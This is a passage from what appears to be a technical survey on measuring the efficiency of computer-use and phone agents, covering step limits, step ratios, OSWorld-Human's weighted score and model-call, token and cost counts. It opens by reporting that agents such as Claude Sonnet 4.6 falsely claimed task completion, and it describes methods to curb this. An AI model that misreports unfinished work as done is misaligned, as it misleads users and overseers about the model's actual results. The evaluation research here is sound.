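Stronger models still stop early. On OSWorld with a 100-step limit, Claude Sonnet 4.6 falsely reported completion in 105 of 361 tasks. Han and colleagues added a module that lists visible signs of completion and has a second model check them before the agent may stop. This reduced the number only to 91, or 91.9% of the failed tasks. False completion was far more common for this agent than looping, which occurred in 9.1% of failed tasks.

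Making an agent more reluctant to stop can cause more runs to reach the step limit. Lee and Choi's method samples four more actions whenever the agent proposes to stop, and accepts the stop only if every valid sample is also a stop. For OpenCUA-7B with a limit of 100 steps, this reduced false completions from an average of 241 to 172 per round of 361 tasks. Success rose from 26.1% to 30.6%, or about 16 tasks, but 45 more runs reached the step limit. Similarly, in the SPA-Bench results, agents with fewer early stops tend to have more late ones.

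### Persistence and waste

An agent can waste steps without looping if it keeps trying new approaches to something that can't be done. OSWorld-Pro assigns each step to a subgoal, which makes this waste visible. Zhilin Wang and colleagues report the average number of steps each agent spent on subgoals it completed, feasible subgoals it failed to complete, and infeasible subgoals.

| Agent | Steps per completed subgoal | Steps per failed but feasible subgoal | Steps per infeasible subgoal | Tasks finished |
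|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.2 | 10.5 | 9.5 | 75.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.9 | 28.7 | 39.8 | 76.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.9 | 8.2 | 17.8 | 74.8% |
| Minimax M3 | 21.2 | 64.3 | 80.7 | 28.9% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.5 | 9.9 | 12.5 | 10.2% |

Steps taken on infeasible subgoals are the clearest sign of waste, since the agent could not have completed them. An agent needs some steps to discover that a subgoal is infeasible, but Sonnet 5 takes four times as many as Opus 5 before it moves on or the run ends. These figures depend on identifying infeasible subgoals correctly, which is difficult even for people, so only large differences like this one are informative.

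Steps on failed but feasible subgoals are harder to interpret, because the agent might have succeeded with a little more effort. Opus 5 spends 10.5 steps on such a subgoal, only about three more than it needs for one it completes, so it may sometimes give up too soon. Sonnet 5 spends 28.7 steps, and it completed 89.2% of feasible subgoals, compared with 85.6% for Opus 5. Persistence may explain some of that difference, but the models differ in too many other ways to be sure. The effect of persistence on step count is clearer, as Sonnet 5 averaged 109 steps per task and Opus 5 averaged 76.

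Qwen 3.6 27B spends about as few steps on failed subgoals as Opus 5 does but finishes only a tenth of the tasks, so a low number of these steps isn't good in itself.

Averages also hide occasional long detours. In one run, Opus 5 completed every subgoal but at one point spent 59 steps on actions unrelated to its goal. Neither the success rate nor the progress score reflects this. A loop detector could also miss it, because irrelevant actions don't have to repeat.

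### Low limits and rewards for short runs

A low step limit hides late stopping. Suppose two agents save the dentist appointment at step 8. The first would report completion next, while the second, like the agent in the earlier example, would keep reopening the calendar. With a limit of 8 steps, both runs end with a correct event and look the same. With a limit of 20, the second agent wastes 12 steps, and with a limit of 100 it wastes 92. A low limit can also end a slow run before it reaches the goal, so the run shows the failure but not the agent's habit of stopping late.

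The late-stop rate therefore means little without the step limit. A high limit can hide milder cases. If an agent spends 15 steps rechecking its work before it stops, the run counts as a late stop at a limit of 20 steps but as a correct stop at 50. Reporting the number of steps between reaching the goal and the end of the run would help. MobileAgentBench could supply this number because it already tests for success during the run, unlike benchmarks that inspect the device only at the end.

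Rewarding short runs can favour agents that quit early. If a benchmark ranks agents by average steps over all runs, an agent that quits immediately comes first. The same can happen with a score that combines success and steps. If a success adds 1 point and each step subtracts 0.01, a stuck agent that needs another 30 steps for a 20% chance of success would change its score by an average of 0.20 − 0.30 = −0.10 points by continuing. It scores better by stopping, even if the user would gladly wait for that chance. OSWorld-Human's efficiency score creates some of the same incentive because it deducts for steps in failed runs.

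In training, the penalty can instead apply only to steps that repeat earlier ones, so the agent is not penalized for trying a new approach. Chen and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-8B as an alternative to their own method, and the share of tasks with loops fell from 57.3% to 15.0%.

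## Comparing an agent's steps with a reference solution

Forty steps is far too many for the dentist appointment, but it would be remarkably few for the expense claim on OSWorld 2.0, where one run took 493. To judge whether a run was long, a benchmark needs an estimate of how many steps the task requires. The *step ratio* makes the comparison:

step ratio = *a* / *h*,

where *a* is the number of steps the agent took and *h* is the number of reference steps, the length of a human or annotated solution. With a reference of 8 steps, the muddled 40-step run at the dentist appointment has a ratio of 5.

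### Where the reference steps come from

The easiest reference to obtain is a recording of one person doing the task, but it includes that person's detours. *MAS-Bench* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a set of 139 Android tasks, reduces this problem by having three experienced phone users complete every task as efficiently as they can and using the lowest step count as the reference. The reference averages 9.27 steps for tasks in one app and 17.66 for tasks that involve several.

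For OSWorld-Human, Abhyankar and colleagues recorded the shortest sequence of steps they could find for each of OSWorld's 369 tasks. Most tasks come with a source, such as a forum answer on changing a browser setting, and two graduate students translated these instructions into OSWorld's actions. Where the source was missing or unclear, they worked out the steps themselves. They allowed keyboard shortcuts but generally not scripts, which a typical user wouldn't write. Each student checked the other's work, and the team then ran the actions on the virtual machine to confirm that the evaluator passed them.

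OSWorld-Human also has a grouped count, which treats all the actions an agent could correctly perform from one screenshot as a single step. In their conference slides, Abhyankar and colleagues give the example of printing a report in black and white, where ticking the checkbox and clicking the print button count as one step if both are visible. Grouping cuts the average reference for the spreadsheet program LibreOffice Calc from 13.2 steps to 4.5, because much of the work happens on one sheet. In Chrome, where actions often change what is on the screen, the average falls only from 5.8 to 4.3.

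The choice of reference can double the ratio. Suppose an agent takes 12 steps to add the dentist appointment.

| Reference | Reference steps | Step ratio |
|---|---|---|
| One person's recording, with a wrong tap and its correction | 10 | 1.2 |
| Shortest known route, one action per step | 8 | 1.5 |
| The same route with actions grouped | 5 | 2.4 |

A grouped reference is a fair target only for agents that can batch their actions. If a framework allows only one action per step, even a perfect run of a typical Calc task would have a ratio of about 2.9 (13.2 / 4.5).

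### Routes shorter than the reference

An annotated minimum is only the shortest route the annotators found under their own rules, so an agent can take fewer steps. For example, an agent that writes a script may finish a 13-step spreadsheet task in one step, for a ratio of 0.08.

The design of MAS-Bench makes ratios below 1 common, because the human experts could use only taps, swipes and typing, while some of the agents can also call shortcuts, such as a link that opens a product search directly in the Amazon app. On the tasks it completes, the agent MobileAgentV2 has an average ratio of 1.12 without shortcuts and 0.69 with them. Shortcuts do save steps, but a ratio of 0.69 doesn't mean that the agent navigates a phone better than an expert does.

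Very short routes also distort averages. Suppose an agent completes ten tasks, nine of them in twice the reference steps and the tenth, a 13-step task, in one step by running a script. Its average step ratio is (9 × 2 + 1/13) / 10 = 1.81, so it appears to take nearly twice as many steps as a person. Some benchmarks instead average the inverse, *h* / *a*, which here is (9 × 0.5 + 13) / 10 = 1.75, so the person appears to take nearly twice as many steps as the agent.

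Capping *h* / *a* at 1 for each task would bring the second average down to 0.55, which describes the typical run better. Benchmark maintainers could also adopt the agent's shorter route as the new reference. This would keep the reference equal to the shortest known route, but it would change every agent's score on the task, so the maintainers would have to rescore old results.

### OSWorld-Human's Weighted Efficiency Score

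A step ratio says nothing about whether the agent succeeded, so Abhyankar and colleagues combine the two in a Weighted Efficiency Score (WES). Let *r* be 1 if the agent completed a task and 0 if it failed, and let *n* be the number of tasks. The first part of the score gives credit for successes:

WES⁺ = (1/*n*) × Σ *r* × (*h* / *a*).

A success in twice the reference steps therefore earns half a point, and a failure earns nothing. The second part is a penalty for long failures. If *f* is the average number of steps in the failed runs and *S* is the agent's step limit, then

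WES = WES⁺ × (1 − *f* / *S*).

Here are three invented tasks with a limit of 50 steps.

| Task | Reference steps | Agent's steps | Result | *r* × (*h* / *a*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change a browser setting | 6 | 12 | Success | 0.5 |
| Rename a folder | 4 | 5 | Success | 0.8 |
| Fill in a spreadsheet column | 13 | 40 | Failure | 0 |

WES⁺ is (0.5 + 0.8 + 0) / 3 = 43.3%. The only failure, the spreadsheet task, took 40 steps, so the multiplier is 1 − 40/50 = 0.2 and the final score is 8.7%, even though the agent completed two of the three tasks. If the agent had given up on the spreadsheet after 10 steps and done the other two tasks in the same way, the multiplier would have been 0.8 and the score 34.7%.

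The multiplier depends on how long the failed runs are but not on how many there are. An agent that completes 99 of 100 tasks by the shortest route and runs to the step limit on the last one gets 0.99 × 0 = 0. Abhyankar and colleagues say a multiplier near zero indicates an agent that fails most tasks and exhausts its budget, but an agent that fails only a few tasks can also have one. This matters more for current agents than for those they tested, because current agents fail less often.

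An earlier formula avoided the problem. In the June 2025 preprint, Abhyankar and colleagues reported the penalty as a separate number:

WES⁻ = −(1/*n*) × Σ (1 − *r*) × (*a* / *S*).

The preprint omits the 1/*n* in both parts, but the stated ranges imply it. The agent with one failure in 100 would have a WES⁺ of 0.99 and a WES⁻ of −0.01. For the three tasks in the table, WES⁻ is −(40/50) / 3 = −0.27.

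### The sixteen agents and the changing headline

Abhyankar and colleagues scored the published trajectories of 16 agents from the OSWorld leaderboard. The best agent completed 41.4% of the tasks, less than half of what the top models now score on the corrected benchmark.

The table lists the six agents that worked from screenshots alone. The WES⁺ column comes from the conference submission, and the other columns come from the published paper.

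| Agent (step limit) | Success | WES⁺ | WES | WES, grouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent S2 with Gemini 2.5 (50) | 41.4% | 28.2% | 15.6% | 9.6% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 (100) | 40.3% | 23.7% | 14.4% | 9.1% |
| InfantAgent (50) | 35.0% | 13.3% | 8.4% | 5.3% |
| Agent S2 with Claude 3.7 (50) | 34.5% | 20.0% | 6.6% | 4.4% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B (100) | 26.5% | 12.4% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| UI-TARS-72B-DPO (50) | 23.7% | 15.6% | 11.0% | 7.4% |

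The other ten entries, older general-purpose models with a limit of 15 steps, completed between 0.8% and 11.7% of the tasks and had WES values between 0.1% and 8.5%.

UI-TARS-72B-DPO completed the fewest tasks of the six agents but ranks third on WES. Agent S2 with Claude 3.7 did better on both success and WES⁺, and fell behind on WES only because of its failed runs, which used about 64% of the step limit on average by the submission's figures, compared with 21% for UI-TARS-72B-DPO. A user who can wait for an answer would probably still prefer Agent S2.

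Abhyankar and colleagues write in their conference submission that the best agent falls from 42.5% success to 17.4% on the weighted score, but their table shows that the two figures belong to different agents. UI-TARS-1.5 had the 42.5% success rate (40.3% in the published version) and a grouped WES⁺ of 14.3%. Agent S2 with Gemini 2.5 had the grouped WES⁺ of 17.4% and a success rate of 41.4%. The published paper uses Agent S2 for the whole comparison, in which it falls from 41.4% success to a weighted score of 15.6% with single actions and 9.6% with grouped ones.

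The best-known claim from this work, about how many more steps leading agents take than necessary, also changed. The figure was 1.4 to 2.7 times in the preprint and is 2.7 to 4.3 times in Abhyankar and colleagues' abstract for MLSys 2026, a machine-learning systems conference. The newer figures are Agent S2's success rate divided by its weighted scores (41.4 / 15.6 = 2.7 and 41.4 / 9.6 = 4.3).

The penalty for failures accounts for the increase. In the submission, Agent S2 had a WES⁻ of −0.26 and failed 58.6% of the tasks, so its average failed run used 0.26 / 0.586 = 44% of the limit. The new multiplier is therefore about 0.56. Multiplying the old WES⁺ values of 28.2% and 17.4% by it gives 15.7% and 9.7%, almost exactly the published scores.

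The figure "2.7 to 4.3 times" mixes the length of successful runs with the length of failed ones, so it is not a step ratio. Dividing the success rate by WES⁺ removes the failures and gives 1.5 for single actions and 2.4 for grouped ones. These are harmonic means of the step ratio over the tasks Agent S2 completed, and an ordinary average would be the same or higher. They are the best estimate available from the papers of how indirect the agent's successful runs were.

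Between the preprint and the submission, the average single-action reference for the code editor VS Code dropped from 6.3 steps to 3.6, and those for the other applications also fell, yet no agent's WES⁺ changed. Shorter references should have lowered the scores, so it is unclear which step counts the published results use. It is also unclear why GPT-4o, working from screenshots and the interface tree, rose from a WES⁺ of 6.7% to a WES of 8.5%, since a penalty alone can't raise a score.

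### Why averages over successes mislead

Leaving out failures makes the step ratio easier to interpret, but the tasks used to measure each agent then depend on which ones it completes. Suppose two agents each attempt five easy tasks, with reference solutions of 5 steps each, and five hard tasks, with reference solutions of 20 steps each.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks | Completes all five, in 6 steps each (ratio 1.2) | Completes all five, in 5 steps each (ratio 1.0) |
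| Hard tasks | Fails all five | Completes all five, in 40 steps each (ratio 2.0) |
| Average ratio over successes | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Average ratio over tasks both completed | 1.2 | 1.0 |

Agent A has the better average, although B completed twice as many tasks and took fewer steps on every task that A completed. Comparing the two agents only on the tasks both completed, as in the last row, corrects this, and the number of those tasks should be published with the result. This comparison covers only tasks the weaker agent can do, so it leaves out B's long runs on the hard tasks. B's success rate and its ratio on the hard tasks should therefore be reported as well.

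Averaging over all tasks does not solve the problem, as MAS-Bench shows. Zhao and colleagues define the step ratio both over all tasks and over successes, but their main results give only the ratio over successes and the average number of steps. Dividing that average by the human average of 12.11 steps gives a rough ratio for all tasks. The agents below all used Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Agent | Success | Average steps | Average steps / 12.11 | Ratio over successes |
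|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileAgent-E | 25.9% | 4.8 | 0.40 | 0.86 |
| M3A | 50.3% | 16.7 | 1.38 | 1.13 |
| MobileAgentV2 | 35.2% | 19.3 | 1.59 | 1.12 |
| MobileAgentV2 with shortcuts | 63.3% | 12.9 | 1.07 | 0.69 |

Across all its runs, MobileAgent-E takes less than half as many steps as an expert, but Zhao and colleagues explain that errors often end those runs early. When only successful runs are counted, the ratio of its steps to the expert's is more than twice as high. This higher ratio is based on only about 36 completed tasks, three of which involved more than one app.

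MAS-Bench corrects for part of the difference in difficulty. It averages the ratio separately for single-app and multi-app tasks, then weights the two averages by the number of tasks in the benchmark (92 and 47) rather than by the number each agent completed. An agent therefore can't improve its average by failing the multi-app tasks. However, this weighting makes the result noisier, since MobileAgent-E's three multi-app successes carry a third of the weight in its ratio.

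Harder tasks don't always have higher ratios, so the bias can go either way. M3A's ratio rises from 1.06 on single-app tasks to 1.26 on multi-app ones, but the ratio for the model GLM-4.5V without shortcuts falls from 1.21 to 1.17. One reason is that a single wasted step adds 0.2 to the ratio of a 5-step task but only 0.05 to that of a 20-step task.

### Recent results on phones

*AppSim-Bench* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides newer phone results. It has 557 tasks in simulated versions of 17 popular apps. The paper reports "action overhead" for 19 agents, which is the average of *a* / *h* over each agent's successful runs, where *a* is the number of valid actions. Each run was limited to 50 steps. The last column below, calculated from the paper's results by task length, shows how many of each agent's successes came from tasks with a reference solution of five steps or fewer.

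| Agent | Success | Action overhead | Average actions, all tasks | Runs that reached the limit | Successes on short tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 29.1% | 1.56 | 10.9 | 16 | 67% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 22.6% | 1.67 | 24.8 | 226 | 67% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 49.9% | 1.69 | 10.8 | 14 | 57% |
| AgentCPM-GUI | 10.1% | 1.71 | 24.8 | 242 | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50.3% | 1.98 | 14.0 | 33 | 59% |

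GPT-5.4 has the lowest overhead of all 19 agents, but it completed 162 tasks, compared with 280 for Claude Opus 4.7. AgentCPM-GUI has almost the same overhead as Gemini 3 Pro, but 48 of its 56 successes were on short tasks and none were on tasks whose reference solution has 11 or more steps. Gemini 3 Pro completed 45 of those. Feng and colleagues note that the specialised phone agents have short trajectories on the few tasks they solve.

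UI-TARS-1.5-7B has a slightly lower overhead than Gemini 3 Pro, even though it took more than twice as many actions per task and reached the step limit in 41% of its runs. This is because the overhead excludes failed runs, where UI-TARS-1.5-7B took most of its wasted actions.

The paper doesn't give overheads for tasks that two agents both completed, so it is unclear whether GPT-5.4 is really more direct than Opus 4.7. Only two of the 557 tasks (0.36%) were completed by every agent, which is too few to compare all the agents on the same tasks. Comparing agents in pairs would provide far more shared tasks, up to 162 for GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7.

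The step limit also lowers the measured overhead for long tasks. With a limit of 50 steps, the ratio for a successful run can be at most 2.5 on a 20-step task, but up to 12.5 on a 4-step task. A run that would have finished the 20-step task in 60 steps counts as a failure, so the average excludes it.

### Checking and wandering

Suppose one agent saves the dentist appointment in eight steps, then takes two more to reopen it and check the time. Another agent also takes ten steps, because it taps the wrong day and has to go back before saving the appointment. Both have a step ratio of 1.25, even though only the first checked its work.

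The references leave little room for such checks. OSWorld-Human lists the minimum steps needed to pass, and MAS-Bench uses the fastest of three experts who were trying to be quick. A careful person doing the same job for an employer might well take more steps than the reference, which would put their ratio above 1.

Some extra looks at the screen are necessary. In *cua-speedrun*, a platform for measuring agents' speed, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a faster connection to the desktop, so a screenshot could arrive before the application had responded. In one run, the agent opened the "Save As" dialog, but the screenshot it got back didn't show it. The agent requested a second screenshot 5.8 seconds later, without acting in between, and the dialog was there. Without the second screenshot, the agent might have typed the file name into the document.

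In other runs, the extra steps are wasted. On 50 OSWorld tasks, Aggarwal and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash Preview averaged 56.0 steps with low reasoning effort and 32.5 with medium effort. Its average score, which includes partial credit, was 33.6% with low effort and 57.6% with medium effort. With low effort, it kept repeating actions that didn't work, such as trying to enter spreadsheet text through key combinations.

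A score that deducts for every extra step can rank a less reliable agent higher. Suppose that, over many tasks like the dentist appointment, an agent succeeds 80% of the time in eight steps. With a two-step check at the end, it corrects half of its errors, so it succeeds 90% of the time, and for simplicity every run takes ten steps. Its WES⁺ falls from 0.80 × 8/8 = 80% to 0.90 × 8/10 = 72%. With a limit of 50 steps, the penalty for failures widens the gap, and the final scores are 67% without the check and 58% with it.

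A developer can find out whether an agent's extra steps are useful by running it on the same tasks with its checks switched off. If the success rate falls, the checks were catching mistakes. If it stays the same, they were probably unnecessary on those tasks, though they may still matter where mistakes are more common. For a single run, someone has to read the trajectory to see what the agent did with the extra steps.

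## Counting model calls as a measure of cost

An agent can also check its work without taking extra steps, as the AndroidWorld agent M3A does with a second model call in each step. The extra calls don't raise its step ratio, but model calls usually account for most of an agent's cost and delay, so some papers count them as well as steps.

### One task, four designs

Suppose a task needs 20 actions, and four agents perform the same 20 without a mistake. They differ only in how they use their models:

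- The plain agent makes one call per step, and each call returns one action.
- Agent S2, one of the frameworks scored on OSWorld-Human, starts with one call that retrieves notes on similar tasks. In every step, it then makes one call to plan the action and another to reflect on whether the action worked.
- GTA1, another desktop framework, makes four calls at once in every step, each of which proposes an action. A fifth call picks one of the proposals.
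- The batching agent returns four actions per call.

Agent S2 and GTA1 also use a small model that turns an instruction such as "click Save" into screen coordinates. The table assumes every action needs this step. The last column shows how many times the agent has to wait for a large model, counting parallel calls as one wait.

| Design | Steps | Large-model calls | Small-model calls | Waits for a large model |
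|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call per step | 20 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Agent S2 | 20 | 1 + 20 + 20 = 41 | 20 | 41 |
| GTA1 | 20 | 80 + 20 = 100 | 20 | 40 |
| Four actions per call | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The first three agents take the same number of steps, but GTA1 makes five times as many large-model calls as the plain agent. It also makes more than twice as many as Agent S2, but waits for model responses about as often because its four proposals are generated in parallel. GTA1's call count is therefore a better measure of its monetary cost than of its delay.

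Real runs take more calls than these counts. OSWorld-Human, a study by Abhyankar and colleagues that describes both frameworks, reports that Agent S2 plans again after each completed part of a task. GTA1 repeats any proposal call that returns no valid action, so a single step can take up to 12 proposal calls. Twenty steps at that maximum would take 260 large-model calls instead of 100.

Calls to the small locating models should be counted in a separate column. Counting every call equally would give Agent S2 61 calls and GTA1 120. But the locating models in the study had about 7 billion parameters, ran on a single graphics card, received one screenshot at a time and returned 12 tokens. In GTA1, locating accounts for at most a sixth of the calls and less than 1% of the cost.

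Leaving small models out of the count would hide a common cause of waste, though. In 23% of GTA1's failures, the planning calls produced the right action but the locating model kept returning the wrong coordinates. One run spent 100 steps trying to click the "Open" button in VS Code, which took at least 500 large-model calls at five or more per step.

### Moving the work to a smaller model

The batching agent makes fewer model calls by looking at the screen less often. Other agents reduce the published count by having something else do the work.

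*EcoAgent* (Yi, Hu and colleagues, 2025) moves most of the work to small models meant to run on the phone. GPT-4o runs in the cloud and writes a plan with an expected result for each step. A model with 2 or 4 billion parameters carries out the steps. Another small model checks each new screen against the expected result and summarises the screen in 50 to 150 tokens, whereas a screenshot would take more than 1,400. GPT-4o makes a new plan only when a step fails.

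The table shows their results on AndroidWorld. All three agents used GPT-4o in the cloud, and the last column is the average number of tokens divided by the average number of calls.

| Agent | Success | Steps | Cloud calls | Cloud tokens | Tokens per cloud call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppAgent | 11.2% | 6.46 | 6.46 | 15,309 | 2,370 |
| M3A | 28.4% | 7.18 | 13.39 | 87,469 | 6,532 |
| EcoAgent with OS-Atlas | 27.6% | 5.33 | 1.53 | 3,240 | 2,118 |

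EcoAgent finishes almost as many tasks as M3A with about a ninth of the cloud calls. It uses 27 times fewer tokens, because M3A's calls are also about three times as long. Yi and colleagues write that EcoAgent has about a fifteenth of AppAgent's cost, but their table shows a smaller saving, with about a quarter of the calls and a fifth of the tokens.

The count of 1.53 leaves out every call to the small models. If acting, checking and summarising each take one call per step, a successful run makes about 16 such calls (5.33 × 3). These calls are free, but they take time and use the phone's battery, and Yi and colleagues acknowledge that current phones still struggle to run all the models. The count can also be misleading, since OS-Atlas makes no cloud calls when tested by itself but finishes only 4.3% of the tasks.

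The averages also cover only successful runs, which creates the same selection problem as a step ratio over successes. EcoAgent fails 72% of the tasks, and failed runs probably need more new plans. If failed runs averaged five cloud calls each, the average over all attempts would be 0.276 × 1.53 + 0.724 × 5, or about 4.0, more than twice the published 1.53.

Cloud calls are still the right measure of how much an agent depends on a paid remote model, but the average should include failed tasks and appear beside the number of calls made on the phone.

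### Moving the work to an earlier time

*GraphPilot* (Yu, Luo and Chen, 2026) explores an app before the user gives it a task, and uses a model to describe what each page and button does. It stores the descriptions as a graph, with a link for each button that leads to another page. When a task arrives, the model receives the whole graph and plans every action in one call. A validator, which doesn't use a model, then checks the plan against the links and sends it back if a step is impossible.

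On 158 tasks in 13 Android apps, GraphPilot averaged 1.03 model calls per task, while Mind2Web and AutoDroid, two agents that choose one action at a time, both averaged 4.54. GraphPilot also completed more tasks (74.1%, against 65.2% and 62.0%).

GraphPilot reduced the number of calls by 77.3%, but it reduced the time spent on them by only 70.4% compared with Mind2Web and 66.7% compared with AutoDroid. Its average call therefore took about 30% longer than Mind2Web's and 47% longer than AutoDroid's. That makes sense, because in each call the model has to read a description of the app and write a whole plan.

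The figure of 1.03 doesn't include the calls that built the graph. GraphPilot makes one call for each new page and one for each new button it tries, which comes to 220 calls for a hypothetical app with 20 pages and ten buttons on each. It saves 3.51 calls per task, so it would take about 63 tasks to make up for those 220 calls. A company with thousands of users could share one graph among them, and the preparation would then add almost no calls per task, at least until an update changed the app. A person who prepared an app for only five tasks would make far more calls than with AutoDroid.

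The test also suits a one-call agent. A task counts as complete only if the planned actions match a recording exactly, so nothing unexpected can happen. In a live app, a pop-up could make the rest of the plan useless, and recovering would take more calls. The other two agents' identical averages are presumably the average length of the recordings, so they would include no wasted calls either.

### Reusing stored experience

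*SkillDroid* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) does the preparation during normal use. The first time a user asks for an alarm, a model works through the clock app step by step. If the run succeeds, SkillDroid saves the actions as a "skill" with a blank for the time. The next time the user asks for an alarm, SkillDroid fills in the blank and replays the actions without calling a model.

The test had 150 rounds of 15 kinds of task, with increasingly varied wording. Chen and colleagues list the average number of model calls and the average time for each way a round could go.

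| What happened | Rounds | Model calls | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay, no model needed | 35 | 0 | 36.0 s |
| Replay after a model confirmed that the skill fitted the request | 32 | 1.0 | 54.7 s |
| Replay with a model's help on single steps | 12 | 5.0 | 50.9 s |
| Failed replay, then a model took over | 29 | 10.1 | 113.2 s |
| No replay, model-led from the start | 42 | 11.6 | 84.0 s |

Call counts predict time poorly here. The rounds with five calls were slightly faster than those with one. The rounds in which replay failed took the longest, although they used fewer calls than the rounds that a model led from the start. Even a replay without a model took 36 seconds, because the app still has to open, respond and show its next screen.

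SkillDroid averaged 5.8 model calls per round, and the same agent without stored skills averaged 11.3. That is a 49% reduction, but the average round was only 18% faster (69.0 seconds instead of 84.1). Part of the reduction in calls comes from SkillDroid failing less often. The agent without skills failed 57 rounds, and in 46 of them it kept calling the model until it reached the 20-step limit.

The reduction in model calls also depends on repetition. In the first 15 rounds, when there was nothing to replay, SkillDroid made 9.2 calls per round and the other agent made 9.4. In the last 45 rounds, the averages were 4.2 and 12.6. Someone who sets an alarm every evening would benefit, but someone who rarely repeats a request would see hardly any difference. A benchmark that runs each task once would not measure this reduction.

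### Equal calls, unequal delay

Model calls are the right place to look for delay in a desktop agent. Abhyankar and colleagues timed Agent S2 and GTA1 on 39 OSWorld tasks, and the table shows the average share of time that each kind of work took. (The published shares for Agent S2 add up to 97%.)

| | Agent S2 | GTA1 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 53.5% | 74.6% |
| Reflection | 33.6% | none |
| Choosing among proposals | none | 22.5% |
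| Retrieval | 3.1% | none |
| Locating elements on the screen | 3.9% | 1.8% |
| Screenshots and actions | 3.3% | 1.1% |

Large-model calls take up about 90% of Agent S2's time and 97% of GTA1's. A faster mouse would make almost no difference to either.

However, each call has a longer prompt than the last, because both frameworks send the model the history of the run, including earlier screenshots. Abhyankar and colleagues found that a late step can take three times as long as an early one.

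Suppose an agent's first call in a task takes 10 seconds, and the time per call grows evenly to 30 seconds at the 50th call. A 50-step task then takes 50 calls × an average of 20 seconds = 1,000 seconds, or almost 17 minutes. Five 10-step tasks also need 50 calls, but no call takes longer than 14 seconds, and all five tasks together take just under 10 minutes.

The number of screenshots the model processes grows even faster. By the same sum as for the dentist appointment, a 20-step run that keeps every screenshot processes 210. Two 10-step runs also make 20 calls but process only 110 in total. The batching agent in the first example makes five calls and processes 15 screenshots, which is a quarter of the plain agent's calls and a fourteenth of its screenshots.

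Two agents that make the same number of calls can also differ in delay because one model reasons for longer before it answers. *MobiBench* (Im, Jo and colleagues, 2025) ran GPT-5.1 on recorded phone tasks at several levels of reasoning effort. The number of calls stayed the same because the agent saw the same recorded screens each time. Going from no reasoning to high effort raised the time per task from 43 to 134 seconds, the cost from $0.065 to $0.11, and the success rate from 40.6% to 44.3%.

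Some delays don't involve a model. Agent S2 can read the interface tree as well as the screenshot, and producing the tree takes 3 to 26 seconds, depending on the application. Over 20 steps, that adds between one and almost nine minutes. Office programs with thousands of elements on the screen are the slowest.

### Calls against tokens and money

In OSWorld 2.0, each step is one turn of the agent's model, so the number of steps is a reasonable count of the agent's model calls. The published averages let readers compare this count with the tokens and money the agents used. The table's figures are per task, with a limit of 500 steps.

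| Agent | Steps | Actions | Output tokens | Cost | Cost per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, one action per step | 190.5 | 190.5 | 259,500 | $76 | $0.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, batched | 103 | 481.8 | 224,000 | $72 | $0.70 |
| GPT-5.5, batched | 95.2 | 149.8 | 37,100 | $26 | $0.27 |
| MiniMax M3, one action per step | 326.7 | 326.7 | 70,800 | $2.40 | $0.007 |

Batched Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 take similar numbers of steps but differ in cost, and their output tokens differ sixfold. MiniMax M3 takes the most steps and is by far the cheapest. Estimating cost from steps or calls would therefore put these agents in a badly wrong order.

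The two Opus 4.8 rows are the more useful comparison because they use the same model. Batching cut its steps by 46%, from 190.5 to 103, while it took two and a half times as many actions. Output tokens fell by only 14% and cost by 5%. Opus 4.7 shows the same pattern. Batching halved its steps, but it still produced about 150,000 output tokens per task, and its cost fell only from $35.80 to $33.60. With batching, the model evidently does more thinking and writing in each remaining call.

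Fewer calls may not save time in this framework. Yuan and colleagues argue that the number of steps is the measure that matters for interactive use, since each step adds delay and another chance for the screen to change. But the framework pauses for three seconds after each action, and batching leads to more actions. With 481.8 actions instead of 190.5, the pauses for Opus 4.8 grow from about 10 minutes per task to 24. The 87.5 calls that batching saves would have to take about 10 seconds each to make up for that. With a shorter pause, batching would look much better.

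Output tokens don't account for the full cost either, because providers also charge for input tokens. Input made up 69% of GTA1's cost in the OSWorld-Human study. An agent that writes little but rereads a long history at every step can therefore be expensive despite a modest output count. (The study's dollar amounts need some care, because Abhyankar and colleagues put the average at $2.43 per task, but their totals come to about $307 for 39 tasks, or $7.87 each.)

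Zhilin Wang and colleagues report steps, output tokens and cost for 14 models on OSWorld-Pro. In the five rows below, a different model ranks first on each of these three measures.

| Agent | Tasks finished | Steps | Output tokens | Token cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 39.3% | 42.2 | 125,871 | $5.51 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74.8% | 53.3 | 39,595 | $9.56 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.4% | 60.2 | 41,377 | $0.51 |
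| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 76.0 | 23,493 | $3.36 |
| MiniMax M3 | 28.9% | 201.3 | 36,952 | $1.04 |

Kimi K3 takes the fewest steps of the five agents in the table but writes the most tokens per step, almost 3,000 compared with about 300 for Opus 5. Counting only steps would therefore make it look the most efficient. Zhilin Wang and colleagues suggest that Kimi attempts more actions in each step, and that many of the extra tokens are reasoning.

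By contrast, Sol and Luna take similar numbers of steps, output similar numbers of tokens and finish almost the same share of tasks, but Sol costs nearly 19 times as much. Most of that difference comes from the price per token, which counts of steps and output tokens don't include.

### Choosing between calls, tokens, money and time

Ideally, a unit of cost would stay the same from year to year, give the same result when someone else measures it, and matter to the person using the agent, but none of the four units does all three.

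| Unit | Does it stay stable? | Can others reproduce it? | Does it matter to a user? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model calls | Yes, for a fixed model and framework | Yes, if the paper states which calls it counts | Only indirectly |
| Tokens | Yes, for a fixed model and framework | Mostly, from the provider's usage records | Only indirectly |
| Money | No, since prices change | Yes, from token counts and a dated price list | Yes, for whoever pays |
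| Elapsed time | No, since it depends on hardware, server load and the network | Only roughly | Yes, for whoever is waiting |

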